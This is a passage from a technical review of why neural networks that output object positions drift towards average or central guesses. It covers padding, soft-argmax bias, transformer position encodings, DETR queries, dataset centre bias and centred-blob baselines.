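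This is relevant to the red mug because a network has to look at the right place before it can report the position. But the parallel is incomplete, since repeating a number within a sequence differs from giving the best constant guess for every input. Language models are a closer parallel to identification. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), they first predict words from their overall frequencies, and then, in a narrow window of training, form a circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts whatever followed it. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that this circuit takes longer to form when the context is longer. More objects on the table might similarly lengthen the plateau, because the network would have more candidates to match against the words.

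The closest evidence from networks that output positions comes from DETR, a transformer that outputs a box for each object in a picture. Its attention starts out nearly uniform over the picture, and *Rethinking Transformer-based Set Prediction for Object Detection* (2020) found that it was still becoming more concentrated after 100 passes through the training data. *Conditional DETR for Fast Training Convergence* (2021) found that after 50 passes, one part of the attention depended on position and not on the particular image, while the part that should have matched image content was still too weak to locate the edges of objects precisely. DETR needed about 500 passes to perform well. This fits the account of a slow search for where to look, but neither paper measured whether the early boxes were at the average training position, and DETR does eventually leave the plateau.

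Training can start slowly even when the object is easy to identify. *An Intriguing Failing of Convolutional Neural Networks and the CoordConv Solution* (2018) trained networks to convert between coordinates and pictures of a single square. There was nothing to confuse the square with, yet ordinary convolutional networks took far longer to learn the task than networks that received each pixel's coordinates as an extra input. To show that weak identification causes a plateau, an experiment would have to vary the number of distractors while keeping the rest of the task the same.

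### What happens on unfamiliar pictures

A network that has learned to find the mug can still return to the constant guess. Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on inputs that differed from the training data, such as sketches instead of photographs, clip art instead of product pictures, blurred faces, skin images from patients in other countries, and product reviews by different users. They used cross-entropy for classification, squared error for predicting rewards, and a likelihood loss for continuous quantities such as a person's age.

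To score how unfamiliar a test set was, Kang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish its inputs from the training inputs. The score is the average probability the classifier assigns to the correct answer on test inputs, so 0.5 means it can't tell the two sets apart and 1 means it always can. The higher the score, the closer the networks' predictions generally were to the best constant guess. This held for all three losses and both convolutional networks and transformers.

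The score has a weakness that matters for object localisation. If a test set contained only the training pictures with the mug on the left, the classifier could easily recognise that set, even though the network might handle every picture in it well. Kang and colleagues also warn that distances from the constant guess can be compared only between test sets with similar answers. For the review dataset, they kept only test reviews that a network had misclassified, which made the shift stronger than in ordinary use.

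Kang and colleagues argue that networks return to the constant guess because their features shrink on unfamiliar inputs. Each layer responds strongly to certain patterns that are common in the training data. Unfamiliar inputs contain less of those patterns, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer and the bias terms increasingly determine the output. In the digit, object and ImageNet classifiers they examined, the later features shrank as inputs became less familiar. When they calculated what some of these networks would output if the signal at a late layer were zero, the result was close to the best constant guess.

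Networks trained with the likelihood loss predicted a larger standard deviation on unfamiliar inputs. This would be expected if they were returning to the constant guess for that loss, and it is evidence against the outputs simply shrinking towards zero along with the features.

Networks did not always return to the constant guess. For adversarial inputs, which are pictures with small changes calculated to mislead a network, the features grew and the predictions moved away from the constant guess. The network that estimated ages returned to it when Kang and colleagues blurred the faces, but not when they added scattered bright and dark pixels. It then predicted older ages, possibly because it treated the rough texture as wrinkles. So a picture can be very unfamiliar and still contain something that a network responds to strongly. On the kitchen table, a red reflection might draw the prediction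 away from the average position.

Other networks give extreme outputs on unfamiliar inputs. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to calculate x² for x between −3 and 3. At x = 200 it returned about 1,100, and its output would have kept growing for larger x. A version with bounded internal units levelled off at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although no training target exceeded 9 and the average was about 3. Bounded outputs therefore don't have to settle at the average training target. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) finds that, in infinitely wide networks without layer normalisation (a step that rescales the features), some training sets always lead to extreme predictions far from the data. Kang and colleagues nevertheless saw features shrink in image networks both with and without normalisation.

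For a robot, the extreme output may be the safer failure, because a coordinate far outside the picture is easy to reject, while a point in the middle of the table looks like an ordinary answer. Rocha and colleagues make the same point about constants in general. Kang and colleagues show that returning to a constant guess can be useful if the guess is cautious. They trained networks to predict a reward of 1 for a correct classification, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for not answering. With ten classes, the average reward for naming any class is −3.5, so a network that returns to predicting the averages declines to answer, because 0 is the higher reward. A network that outputs only coordinates doesn't have that option.

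### Applying the results to object positions

Neither Rubruck and colleagues nor Kang and colleagues trained networks to locate objects. The proof by Rubruck and colleagues also doesn't carry over directly, because it requires every target to have the same total similarity to all the targets, where similarity means the product of their values. For positions along a table, this total is nearly ten times as large for the mug at 99 centimetres as for the mug at 10. The calculation with the output bias needs no such condition, so it is the better reason to expect a network to predict the average position early in coordinate regression. This early guess also depends less on the data than on the starting point. If positions are measured from the middle of the picture and the network's outputs start near zero, it predicts the centre before it has learned anything.

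The fallback is plausible for networks whose last layer multiplies features by weights and adds a bias, as in the mug example. *Understanding the Limitations of CNN-based Absolute Camera Pose Regression* (2019) describes a family of networks that estimate where a camera was and end this way. If the bias is 45 centimetres and the features add 35 for a mug at 80, halving the features moves the prediction towards the bias, to 62.5, and reducing them to a tenth moves it to 48.5.

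But the bias may not equal the average position. Training only ensures that the bias and the average contribution of the features add up to 45. If the features contribute 20 on average and the bias is 25, the prediction will move towards 25 as the features fade. Kang and colleagues found that the constants were close to the best constant guess in networks that predicted classes or rewards. This would still need to be tested in networks that predict coordinates.

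Networks with other output designs can start with different guesses. *MIST* (2018) finds objects with a convolutional heatmap and trains it through the loss of a later task, such as reading house numbers. Its early guesses were at random locations, and training reinforced those that happened to land near a digit. Many models today are pretrained on other tasks, so results about small random weights may apply only to newly added layers.

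A network can also repeat an answer that is not the average of the training positions. In *GUI-Primitives* (2026), a test of clicking on screen elements, one model answered with the top left corner on about 46 percent of the diagnostic items. *Spatial regularisation for improved accuracy and interpretability in keypoint-based registration* (2025) describes a network for aligning medical scans that placed many of its landmarks close together near the image centre. The network places each landmark at the centre of mass of a map, and a map spread evenly over the image has its centre of mass in the middle, wherever the training objects were.

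A training set with an off-centre average would help separate these explanations. If the mugs averaged 30 centimetres from the left end of a one-metre table, a network that had learned the best constant guess under squared error would return to 30 centimetres, while one reading a flat map would return to 50.

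## Which parts of a network let it use or drift towards a fixed position?

A network can make a constant guess using only a bias term in its last layer. Networks that output a heatmap seem less prone to this because they consist of convolutions. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, over the picture and computes the same weighted sum at every location. If the red mug moves to the right, its bright spot in the heatmap should move with it, and an empty table should give a flat map. Bias terms don't change this, since each one adds the same amount everywhere.

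Trained convolutional networks respond to position. *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (Islam, Jia and Bruce, 2020) gives examples from a network that marks the most eye-catching region of a picture. The network tended to choose regions near the centre. Cropping a picture slightly moved its contents relative to the centre and changed the network's choice, even though the objects looked the same.

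### How the edge of a picture gives position away

A filter three pixels wide needs a neighbour on each side of its central pixel, but the outermost pixels of a picture lack one. The usual remedy is zero padding, which surrounds the picture with zeros so that the output stays the same size as the input. If a filter adds each pixel to its two neighbours along a row of seven pixels, each with the value 1, the sum is 3 everywhere except at the two ends, where one of the three numbers is a padding zero and the sum is 2.

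| Stage | Values along the row |
|---|---|
| Blank picture | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| After one layer | 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 |
| After two layers | 5, 8, 9, 9, 9, 8, 5 |
| After three layers | 13, 22, 26, 27, 26, 22, 13 |

The output peaks in the middle even though the picture is empty and the filter is the same everywhere. Other weights would put the peak at the edges or on one side, so training can shape the output pattern to fit the positions of the targets. If every target is in the centre, as in the training data of some object trackers, a central peak lowers the loss.

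Each layer in the example spreads the effect of the border one pixel further inward. Wloka and Tsotsos point out in *An Empirical Method to Quantify the Peripheral Performance Degradation in Deep Networks* that real networks also shrink their maps between layers, so one cell in a late layer covers many pixels of the original picture. In a deep network, the affected strip can therefore cover a large part of the picture.

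Islam, Jia and Bruce tested how much information about position a trained network contains. They froze the weights of VGG16, a network trained to name the main object in a photograph. They then trained a small read-out, a single convolution without padding, to turn the network's features into a map that brightens steadily from left to right, whatever the picture. On new photographs, the rank correlation between the read-out's map and the correct one was 0.74 for VGG16 and 0.93 for ResNet-152, a deeper network. It was only 0.01 when the read-out received the raw photograph instead of the features. On a completely black picture, which has no content, the read-out from VGG16's features still reached 0.75.

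The correlation was 0.10 for the first block of layers in VGG16 and 0.66 for the fifth, as expected if the border effect spreads inwards layer by layer. Training also affected the correlation, which rose to 0.98 for a version of VGG16 trained to assign a category to every pixel, a task in which position is informative.

Removing the padding from VGG16 reduced the correlation from 0.74 to 0.38. That comparison probably exaggerates the role of padding, because the network had learned its weights with the padding in place. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Position, Padding and Predictions*, made a fairer comparison by training a five-layer network separately with each kind of border. The correlation was 0.41 with zero padding, 0.30 with circular padding, which fills the border with pixels from the opposite side of the picture, and 0.20 with no padding. Zero padding still gave the highest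 correlation, but the gap between zero padding and no padding was smaller than in VGG16.

The border gives a network only crude information about position. This fits the CoordConv experiments, in which ordinary convolutional networks learned slowly. But a network needs much less precise information to roughly favour the middle than to work out an exact position.

### Removing the padding is not enough

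The border can also change a network's response to an object. Suppose a filter is five pixels wide and has a single non-zero weight, at its right-hand end. Its output at each location is a copy of the pixel two places to the right, so the picture moves two pixels to the left. A bright pixel in the leftmost column moves off the map, while one in the rightmost column stays on it. If the network then takes the largest value in the map, it gets a high value for the pixel on the right and zero for the pixel on the left.

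Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, showed that a network with one such layer and a single filter can learn to distinguish an image patch at the top left from one at the bottom right without error. They also measured how far from the border this works by adding increasingly wide black margins around the picture. ResNet-18, a network of moderate size, could still distinguish the two locations with a margin of 128 pixels. ImageNet pictures are usually 224 pixels wide when a network receives them, so every pixel is within 112 pixels of an edge, which is less than that margin.

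Another of their experiments tested whether a network would use position when the task didn't require it. Each picture showed a red and a green square on black, and the network had to report which was on the left. In training, both squares were near the top when red was on the left and near the bottom when green was on the left. One test set kept this arrangement and the other swapped it. The table also gives the number of placements of a three-pixel-wide filter that include the outermost pixel. A pixel in the middle of the row is always in three placements.

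| Border | Placements that include the outermost pixel | Accuracy, same arrangement | Accuracy, swapped arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No padding | 1 | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Zero padding | 2 | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Circular padding | 3 | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Full convolution | 3 | 89.7% | 89.7% |

Full convolution adds enough zeros for every weight of the filter to pass over every pixel. With full convolution or circular padding, the network treated both test sets alike. The unpadded network relied almost entirely on height. This seems to contradict the finding that padding is the main source of position information, but the two experiments measure different things. On a blank picture, an unpadded network gives the same output at every location, so a read-out can learn little about position. When there is an object near the edge, fewer placements of the filter include it, and the response to it can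 be incomplete in a way that reveals where it is.

Full convolution may help heatmap networks less than this test suggests, because the test's black background was identical to the zeros around it. On a photograph of a table, the filters would still detect the sudden change from wood to zeros. Islam, Jia and Bruce's read-out recovered position from raw photographs better with two rings of zeros, which amounts to full convolution for its filter, than with one ring (a correlation of 0.40 instead of 0.27).

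A network can also favour the middle because it misses objects elsewhere. Wloka and Tsotsos pasted objects into large scenes and moved the frame around them, so that each object kept its surroundings but changed its distance from the edge. Mask R-CNN, a widely used detector, did worse near the edges, especially in the corners. Padding may be responsible, but the training data also contained few objects near the edges, and the experiment can't separate the two causes.

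### Position survives averaging

Many networks average each channel, the map produced by one filter, over the whole picture before the last layer. The output of this step, global average pooling, can still encode position. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, placed small photographs on a black grid and trained a network, with the averaging as its final step, to report which cell each photograph was in, and it was correct every time, even with 49 cells.

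Averaging removes the location of a response within a channel, but the network can still use different channels for different locations. If one channel responds only to objects at the top left, for example, its average is high only for those objects. Shuffling the channels at random before a final layer reduced accuracy on the 49 cells to 21 percent. Accuracy at naming the object in the same kind of picture fell much less, from 82 to 70 percent. A coordinate network with pooled features can therefore still report where the mug is and learn where mugs usually are.

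Position information can help or hurt a network, depending on the task. In *Position, Padding and Predictions*, Islam and colleagues placed objects at random on a white grid of 13 by 13 cells, so that position could not predict the category. Networks with zero padding named 80 percent of the objects correctly, compared with 25 percent for networks without it. Part of that gap may exist because the unpadded networks' maps had to be rescaled. The paper gives texture recognition as a task in which position information can hurt, because a texture is the same wherever it appears.

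The amount of training data also matters, because a network with few examples is more likely to learn coincidental patterns in where objects appear. Kayhan and van Gemert compared zero padding with full convolution on ImageNet. With only 50 pictures per category, full convolution raised accuracy from 26.4 to 31.1 percent, but with all the data the two methods did about equally well.

### Output layers that learn each location separately

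The last step, from features to coordinates, can make a network depend on its training positions much more directly than padding does. A fully connected layer gives every cell of the final map its own weights. If the map has 8 by 8 cells and one channel, the horizontal coordinate is a sum of 64 terms plus a bias, and the layer has to learn from examples which position a response in each cell indicates.

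Nibali and colleagues imagine a training set in which every target is in the left half of the image. The cells on the right are then seldom active, so the output layer's weights for those cells stay close to their random starting values. When a mug appears on the right, the convolutions may respond clearly in the correct cell, but the output layer has never learned to turn that response into a coordinate. The bias and the remaining features then largely determine the predicted position, which can easily be on the left.

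An alternative is soft-argmax, a fixed output layer with no weights to learn, which averages the positions in a heatmap according to their weight. On a scale from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right, a heatmap with 80 percent of its weight at 0.4, 10 percent at 0 and 10 percent at 0.8 gives a coordinate of 0.4. A response on the right therefore produces a coordinate on the right, even if no training target was ever there.

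The left-half case is a thought experiment. On a standard test of human poses, the fixed layer did better than fully connected outputs, but that test didn't separately measure accuracy for people in unusual positions. The fixed layer also doesn't change the earlier layers, so if no training target is ever on the right, the convolutions can still use the border to learn a heatmap that is darker there.

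### Soft-argmax drifts towards the centre of the map

*Bias-Compensated Integral Regression for Human Pose Estimation* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) analyses a separate fault in soft-argmax. Soft-argmax usually turns each score h into a positive weight by taking the exponential of βh, where β is a fixed number that controls how strongly high scores dominate. Because the exponential of zero is 1, every cell with a score of zero keeps a little weight. The average position of these cells is about the centre of the map, so they pull the predicted position towards it.

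Take a heatmap of 64 rows and 48 columns, a size that Gu and colleagues use, with β = 10. Suppose the network has identified the red mug perfectly and gives a score of 1 to its cell, 20 rows above the centre, and 0 to the other 3,071 cells. The mug's cell has a weight of e¹⁰, about 22,026, and the others have a weight of 1 each, for a total of 25,097. A uniform background of weight 1 over all 3,072 cells makes up 12.2 percent of that total, so the answer moves 12.2 percent of the way to the centre. It ends up 17.6 rows above the centre instead of 20, an error of about 10 pixels in a picture 256 pixels high.

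| β | Share of the weight in the uniform background | Reported distance above the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 0.9 rows |
| 10 | 12% | 17.6 rows |
| 20 | less than 0.001% | 20.0 rows |

A broader peak reduces the drift because more cells near the mug have high scores. If the scores form a bell curve with a standard deviation of two cells, the background's share at β = 10 is about 4.7 percent and the answer is off by a little under one row. In either case, the error grows with the target's distance from the centre.

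The correct answer is easy to recover if the other scores really are close to zero. Let C be the total weight, and N the number of cells. The corrected position is

(C × reported position − N × centre) / (C − N)

In the example, this gives (25,097 × 17.55) / 22,025, or 20 rows above the centre. The formula doesn't use the true position, so a network can apply it during and after training. But it removes only the effect of the uniform background. If the blue mug also has a high score, the average still moves towards it.

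Gu and colleagues tested the correction on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, by having a network locate 17 points on each person's body. The correction alone reduced the average error from 9.63 to 9.15 pixels. It also raised average precision, a score out of 100 for how close the points are relative to the person's size, from 68.2 to 71.0. The same network scored 70.5 when it was trained to match a target heatmap and used the highest-scoring cell as its answer. When the network with the corrected soft-argmax was also trained to match the heatmap for the first part of training, the score rose to 71.2 and the error fell to 8.93 pixels.

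Nibali and colleagues argued that stray low scores would cause little trouble, since the loss penalises a network for any score that distorts the average. Gu and colleagues agree that networks learn to compensate, but found that the networks do this by concentrating the heatmap on one or two cells, which makes the answers less accurate. Uncorrected soft-argmax also needed about six times as many passes through the data as heatmap training to reach 80 percent of its final accuracy, although Gu and colleagues attribute this partly to how the loss distributes its corrections over the map.

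Averaging was more accurate on difficult pictures. When five or fewer of a person's joints were visible, the average error was 25.4 pixels with soft-argmax and 28.0 pixels with the highest-scoring cell. This agrees with the earlier calculations for uncertain networks.

The drift differs from a positional shortcut because it always leads to the centre of the map, wherever the training targets were, and occurs even when the network has picked the right object. It could still contribute to the network's return to a constant guess on unfamiliar pictures. Halving the peak score has the same effect as halving β. If unfamiliar lighting reduced the mug's score from 1 to 0.5 and left the other scores at zero, the answer would move from 17.6 rows above the centre to less than one row above it, although the mug's cell would still have the highest score.

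### Vision transformers receive position explicitly

Many current models use a vision transformer instead of convolutions. It cuts the picture into square patches and compares them through attention, which by itself ignores their order. *Active Spatial Guidance*, a 2026 paper on removing position signals, describes the standard remedy as adding a learned vector to each patch to identify its place in the picture. These vectors let the network locate the middle of the picture without relying on border effects.

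Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026), in *What DINO saw*, measured how much positional information remains in the final features. They used microscope images of materials, which have no natural top, bottom or centre. For each image, they used about 2.5 percent of the patches to fit a linear formula that predicts a patch's coordinates from its features, then tested the formula on the remaining patches. A score of 1 means the formula predicts the coordinates perfectly.

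The small versions of DINOv2 and DINOv3, general-purpose models trained without labels, scored 0.86 and 0.97. Some channels in the DINO models were almost pure ramps from one side of the picture to the other, whatever the picture showed. A transformer trained to classify ImageNet pictures scored 0.07, and CLIP, which matches pictures with captions, scored 0.12. The kind of training therefore seems to matter a great deal, though SAM, which was trained with labels to outline objects, scored 0.77. SAM had started from a model trained without labels, so it is unclear where its position signal came from.

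The high score for DINOv3 is surprising because its position encoding is relative. The encoding rotates the internal vectors by an angle that depends on the patch's position, so that a comparison between two patches reflects only the distance between them. To test whether a network can still recover absolute position, Pawlowsky and colleagues trained a single attention layer to output each patch's coordinates from fixed random input. The layer learned to do this both with this relative encoding and with absolute ones. It failed with ALiBi, which lowers the attention between two patches in proportion to their distance, and with no encoding.

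They then retrained DINOv2 and DINOv3 with ALiBi to reproduce the original models' features. They measured distances as if opposite edges of the picture were joined, so that no patch was at an edge. The position scores fell to about zero or below, while DINOv2's accuracy at labelling the parts of ordinary photographs stayed about the same. The position signal came back in a control run that used a fixed absolute encoding instead of ALiBi.

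A linear formula can show that features contain position, but not that a later network uses it. Pawlowsky and colleagues found some evidence that position is used in segmentation. They trained a simple classifier on DINOv2 features and a few hand-drawn labels to separate the parts of a battery material, and the classifier failed to recognise some classes in the centre or at the bottom of the image. *Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation Facilitates Model Understanding* (2026) also reports a strong positional effect in DINOv3 and suggests that this is why the larger versions do worse than smaller ones in its tests. Neither paper tested whether an object detector built on these features defaults to typical positions.

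Whether a transformer benefits from position depends on the data, as it did for convolutional networks. *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (Bruintjes and van Gemert, 2025) compared satellite images, where the relevant feature can be anywhere, with photographs of house numbers, where the task is to read the middle digit. Removing the position vectors improved accuracy on the satellite images but greatly reduced it on the house numbers. Adding a single learned number that scales the position vectors raised accuracy on the satellite images from 90.7 to 91.8 percent.

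Removing the position encoding does not necessarily remove the positional prior. *Active Spatial Guidance* trains a transformer without any built-in position signal, but with an extra task of predicting each patch's coordinates. Since attention alone doesn't encode the order of the patches, the network presumably has to infer their places from their content by learning where things typically appear, for instance that sky is usually at the top.

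### Detectors that start from learned positions

DETR and its successors can also store typical positions in their queries, the set of vectors they start with. Each query gathers information from the picture and becomes either a predicted box or "no object". According to *VOST-SGG* (2025), a paper on describing relations between objects in video, a query has a content part, which specifies what to look for, and a position part, which guides where to look. *DenseBEV* (2025), a paper on detecting objects around a vehicle, states that in the original DETR the content part starts as zeros and training adjusts only the position part.

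The starting queries are therefore the same for every picture, and any location information in them comes from the training set. They resemble the fixed guesses discussed earlier, which can cover a scene well without using the picture. DETR still has to use the picture to decide which queries have found an object and to adjust their boxes. If the picture provides only weak evidence, the learned positions could influence the result more. This would fit the finding that, early in training, part of DETR's attention depended on position rather than the image.

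Later designs made the positions explicit. Some detectors store each query as a point or as a box with a centre, width and height, but still learn these numbers from the training set. Others take their starting positions from the image. *DG-DETR* (2025) describes a common method that scores the features at each image location for confidence and turns the highest-scoring ones into queries. A query can then start at a mug in an unusual place, if the mug's features score highly enough. *DG-DETR* warns that a change in visual style distorts these features, so a detector that depends less on typical positions may depend more on familiar appearance.

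Some recent detectors still use learned positions. *ExQuery* (2026) notes that 3D detectors have moved away from them less uniformly than 2D detectors, and that several rely on learned centre points or boxes. *MDS-DETR* (2026) adds relative positions between queries to help remove duplicate boxes, and observes that most detectors in its family still use absolute position signals to locate objects. These papers describe designs and report accuracy. Measuring how much a detector depends on its learned positions would require an experiment that keeps the objects and the scene the same and moves the targets to places where training rarely put them.

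## How uneven are object positions in real datasets, and how well does a blind guess score?

How much a network can gain from a positional prior depends on how unevenly the targets are distributed. A blind baseline measures this gain directly, because a network could reach the same score without locating any targets.

### Where the skew comes from

Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, and benchmark builders often strengthen the pattern. In MNIST, a widely used collection of handwritten digits, every digit sits in the middle of a black frame, as Szabó and Horváth point out. Researchers testing networks on ImageNet usually resize each picture and cut off its margins, which, according to *Corner Cases*, exploits the central position of most subjects. In an experiment described in *Corner Cases*, researchers enlarged pictures from ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, two test sets of pictures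 unlike those in ImageNet, and cropped them at many places. Accuracy was highest on the central crops, so test sets that differ from ImageNet in other ways can still have subjects concentrated near the centre.

Surroundings also restrict where objects can be. Indoors, the walls keep everything within a few metres of the middle of the room. *Digging Deeper into Egocentric Gaze Prediction* (2019) studies how to predict where people look in video filmed from their own viewpoint. It reports that gaze in one dataset of such video fell mostly in the lower part of the frame, where the hands and table-top objects were.

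An object's size also restricts where its centre can be. If a mug lies wholly inside the picture, its centre can't be closer to the left or right edge than half the mug's width. A mug that fills most of the picture therefore has to be near the middle, whatever the photographer intended.

### Maps and scores of object positions

Szabó and Horváth mapped the centres of all labelled objects in COCO and, separately, the areas their boxes cover. Both maps are bright in the middle and dark around the edges. The map of covered areas exaggerates the skew, because even objects placed at random would make its middle bright. An object half as wide as the picture, for example, always covers the middle column but covers the outermost column only when it touches the edge. The map of centres is therefore the better evidence.

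For ImageNet and CIFAR, a collection of very small photographs, Szabó and Horváth describe the skew only in words, because it is hard to measure without marked positions. *Corner Cases* measures it for ImageNet, using the boxes people have drawn around the main objects. Most box centres are close to the middle of the picture, some lie along its horizontal and vertical axes, and very few are in the corners.

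*Corner Cases* also gives each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories two scores. The size score is the average share of the picture that the object's box covers. The centre score is 1 minus the distance between the object's centre and the picture's centre, also averaged over the category. The distance is the larger of the horizontal and vertical offsets. If offsets are fractions of the picture's width and height, the centre score can range from 0.5 to 1. Toyshops score highest on both measures, while volleyballs have the lowest centre score and balance beams the lowest size score. Most categories have high centre scores, and on average the object's box covers about half of the picture.

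That average size would by itself produce a high centre score. In the table, a square object of a given size is placed at random, wholly inside a square picture. The last column gives the chance that a box of the same size, fixed in the centre, has an intersection over union of at least one half with the object.

| Share of the picture covered | Where the centre can be, in each direction | Expected centre score | Average squared error of guessing the centre | Centred box passes |
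|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | middle 70% | 0.77 | 0.082 | 5% |
| 25% | middle 50% | 0.83 | 0.042 | 25% |
| 50% | middle 29% | 0.90 | 0.014 | 97% |

Guessing the centre gives a squared error of 0.167 for a point-sized target. For an object that covers half the picture, the error is more than nine tenths lower, even if the photographer made no effort to centre it. So a high centre score doesn't prove that people framed their subjects centrally, though they probably did. Whatever the reason, a network that guesses the centre does well whenever objects are large, and it does even better on a box score than on a distance measure.

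### Accuracy near the border

Szabó and Horváth also tested how training on centred objects affects a network. They pasted handwritten digits onto photographs, keeping each digit within the frame, and trained copies of U-Net, a network that labels every pixel, to outline and name the digits. They trained five copies on pictures with digits only in the central 30 percent of the width and height, and five on pictures with digits only outside the central 70 percent.

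The copies trained at the edges did well on central digits, where their loss was 1.9 times as high as on digits near the edge. For the copies trained in the centre, moving the digits to the edge raised the loss more than 16,000-fold, from 0.0004 to about 7. The ratio is so large partly because the starting loss was almost zero, but a cross-entropy of 7 is also poor in absolute terms, equivalent to giving the right label a probability of about 0.1 percent. Szabó and Horváth suspect that zero padding is the cause. A network trained only on central digits never had to learn to ignore padding beside a digit.

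They then took ordinary photographs, ten from each of ten ImageNet categories, and shifted each one horizontally or vertically until its object touched the border. Anything pushed out of the frame reappeared on the opposite side. They did the same to COCO pictures, using one randomly chosen object in each. They also retrained networks on pictures shifted this way, and trained ImageNet networks with circular padding on the original pictures. The table shows the percentage of pictures ResNet-50 named correctly and the average precision of Mask R-CNN's boxes.

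| Training | ResNet-50, original pictures | ResNet-50, object at border | Mask R-CNN, original pictures | Mask R-CNN, object at border |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.1 | 5 | 33.6 | 15.6 |
| Shifted pictures | 66.8 | 61 | 31.7 | 28.4 |
| Circular padding | 71.8 | 65 | not tested | not tested |

Training on shifted pictures reversed most of the drop, but it lowered scores by about five points on the original ImageNet pictures and two on COCO. Two other ImageNet networks gave similar results.

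The size of the drop is somewhat doubtful, because shifting a picture so that it wraps around also creates a seam where its opposite edges meet, and in COCO pictures it can cut other objects in two. Szabó and Horváth reply that small shifts also create a seam and hardly changed the results. But a small shift leaves the seam close to the edge of the frame, so it is not a full control. The networks trained on shifted pictures had also seen many seams, and circular padding creates the same seam in every picture, which may partly explain their recovery.

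*Corner Cases* moved objects without leaving a seam and found much smaller drops in accuracy. It cut the object out of each ImageNet picture, filled the hole with generated background, and pasted the object back in either the centre or the top right corner. When the object filled a sixteenth of the picture, a ResNet-50 trained without data augmentation correctly classified 38.6 percent of objects in the centre and 32.5 percent of those in the corner. When it filled a quarter, the figures were 65.9 and 64.2 percent. Position clearly matters for small objects, but a drop of 67 points probably has another cause as well.

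Generic augmentation did not remove the disadvantage. Training ResNet-50 with a recipe that included random erasing and mixing of pictures improved its results in both places, but the gap for the smallest objects grew from 6 points to 11. Further training on equal numbers of pictures with every combination of size, place and background reduced the gap to 1.5 points. All these experiments measure whether a network recognises or outlines an object in an unusual place, not where a coordinate network would point in the same pictures.

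### The centred map in eye-fixation prediction

Researchers who study eye movements encountered the blind guess early. A fixation is a place where the gaze rests briefly, and a fixation predictor maps where people will look in a picture. *State-of-the-Art in Human Scanpath Prediction* (2021), a comparison of such predictors, cites *The central fixation bias in scene viewing* (2007) for the finding that people tend to look at the centre, though less so as they keep looking.

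Borji, Sihite and Itti (2011), in *Quantifying the relative influence of photographer bias and viewing strategy*, compared 30 predictors on three sets of photographs. A blob in the middle, the same for every photograph, did better than many of the predictors.

Other researchers added the blob to their own predictors. *A Reverse Hierarchy Model for Predicting Eye Fixations* (2014) multiplies the predictor's map, point by point, by a bell curve with a standard deviation of a quarter of the picture's width. *Computational Attention System for Children, Adults and Elderly* (2019) reports that a central blob considerably improved a 2009 predictor trained on recorded eye movements. *Compressed-domain visual saliency models* (2016) calls the centre bias "surprisingly powerful" and notes that some researchers had used it to raise scores without considering the scene's content. For video, *Digging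 Deeper into Egocentric Gaze Prediction* warns that a simple bell curve fitted to the same training videos could replace the gaze predictors of the time.

The blob is partly a correct answer in this task, because people do look at the centre and a faithful predictor should reproduce that habit. But a high score may then depend little on the picture. *How close are we to understanding image-based saliency?* (2014) deals with this by fitting a centre-bias term to the models it compares, so that no model gains an advantage just from having one built in. *State-of-the-Art in Human Scanpath Prediction* uses a baseline that predicts, for each picture, the places where people looked in all the other pictures of the dataset. This baseline doesn't assume that people look at the centre, so it would also capture a skew towards the bottom of the frame, which a central blob would miss.

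Some of the skew came from the experimental procedure. In *The temporal evolution of the central fixation bias in scene viewing* (2016), the central bias shrank when observers had to wait before making their first eye movement.

### A fixed blob against trained localisers

In weakly supervised localisation, researchers try to train networks to locate objects using only pictures labelled with a category, because drawing boxes by hand is expensive. In the standard method, class activation mapping (CAM), a network learns to name the main object, and a heatmap shows how much each location contributed to the name. A program then draws the tightest box around the region where the heatmap is above some threshold.

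*Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020) compared CAM and five later methods with a blind baseline that predicts a blob in the centre of every picture. Cutting the blob at a threshold leaves a disc, and the tightest box around a disc is a square. The box score uses whichever threshold works best, so the baseline amounts to guessing a centred square of whatever size scores best.

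The table gives averages over three network designs. For ImageNet and CUB (bird photographs), the score is the percentage of boxes with an intersection over union of at least one half. For OpenImages (varied photographs), it is a precision score for individual pixels. The last column shows a network trained directly on marked object positions in a few pictures per category.

| Dataset | Centred blob | CAM | Best later method | Trained on a few marked pictures |
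|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 52.5 | 63.5 | 63.8 | 66.3 |
| CUB | 59.7 | 68.8 | 70.8 | 92.0 |
| OpenImages | 45.8 | 59.1 | 59.5 | 68.7 |

On ImageNet, a guess that ignores the picture passes more than half the time, and CAM scores 11 points higher. The five later methods, from 2017 to 2019, beat CAM by at most 2 points on any of the three datasets. Much higher scores than the blob's are possible on the bird photographs (last column), but the weakly supervised methods achieved little of the possible improvement. When Choe and colleagues drew training settings at random, 66 percent of the resulting networks did worse than the blob on CUB.

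A network that scores lower than the blob may still have found the bird. Choe and colleagues suggest that, because every CUB picture contains a bird, a network can tell the species apart by attending only to parts of birds. A box around the head is in the right place but fails the overlap test, while a large centred square passes. In a longer version of the study, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), they add that most of the birds are in the centre, which raises the blob's score.

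The longer version also changes the measures, averaging the box score over three overlap thresholds and giving CUB a pixel score. The blob then scores 48.9 on ImageNet, 55.9 on CUB and 46.7 on OpenImages. Cole, Wilber and colleagues (2022) reimplemented the blob in *On Label Granularity and Object Localization* and got 53.4, 56.8 and 46.0, using the averaged box score for both ImageNet and CUB. The two ImageNet figures nominally use the same measure, so even a baseline with nothing to train can differ by 4.5 points between implementations.

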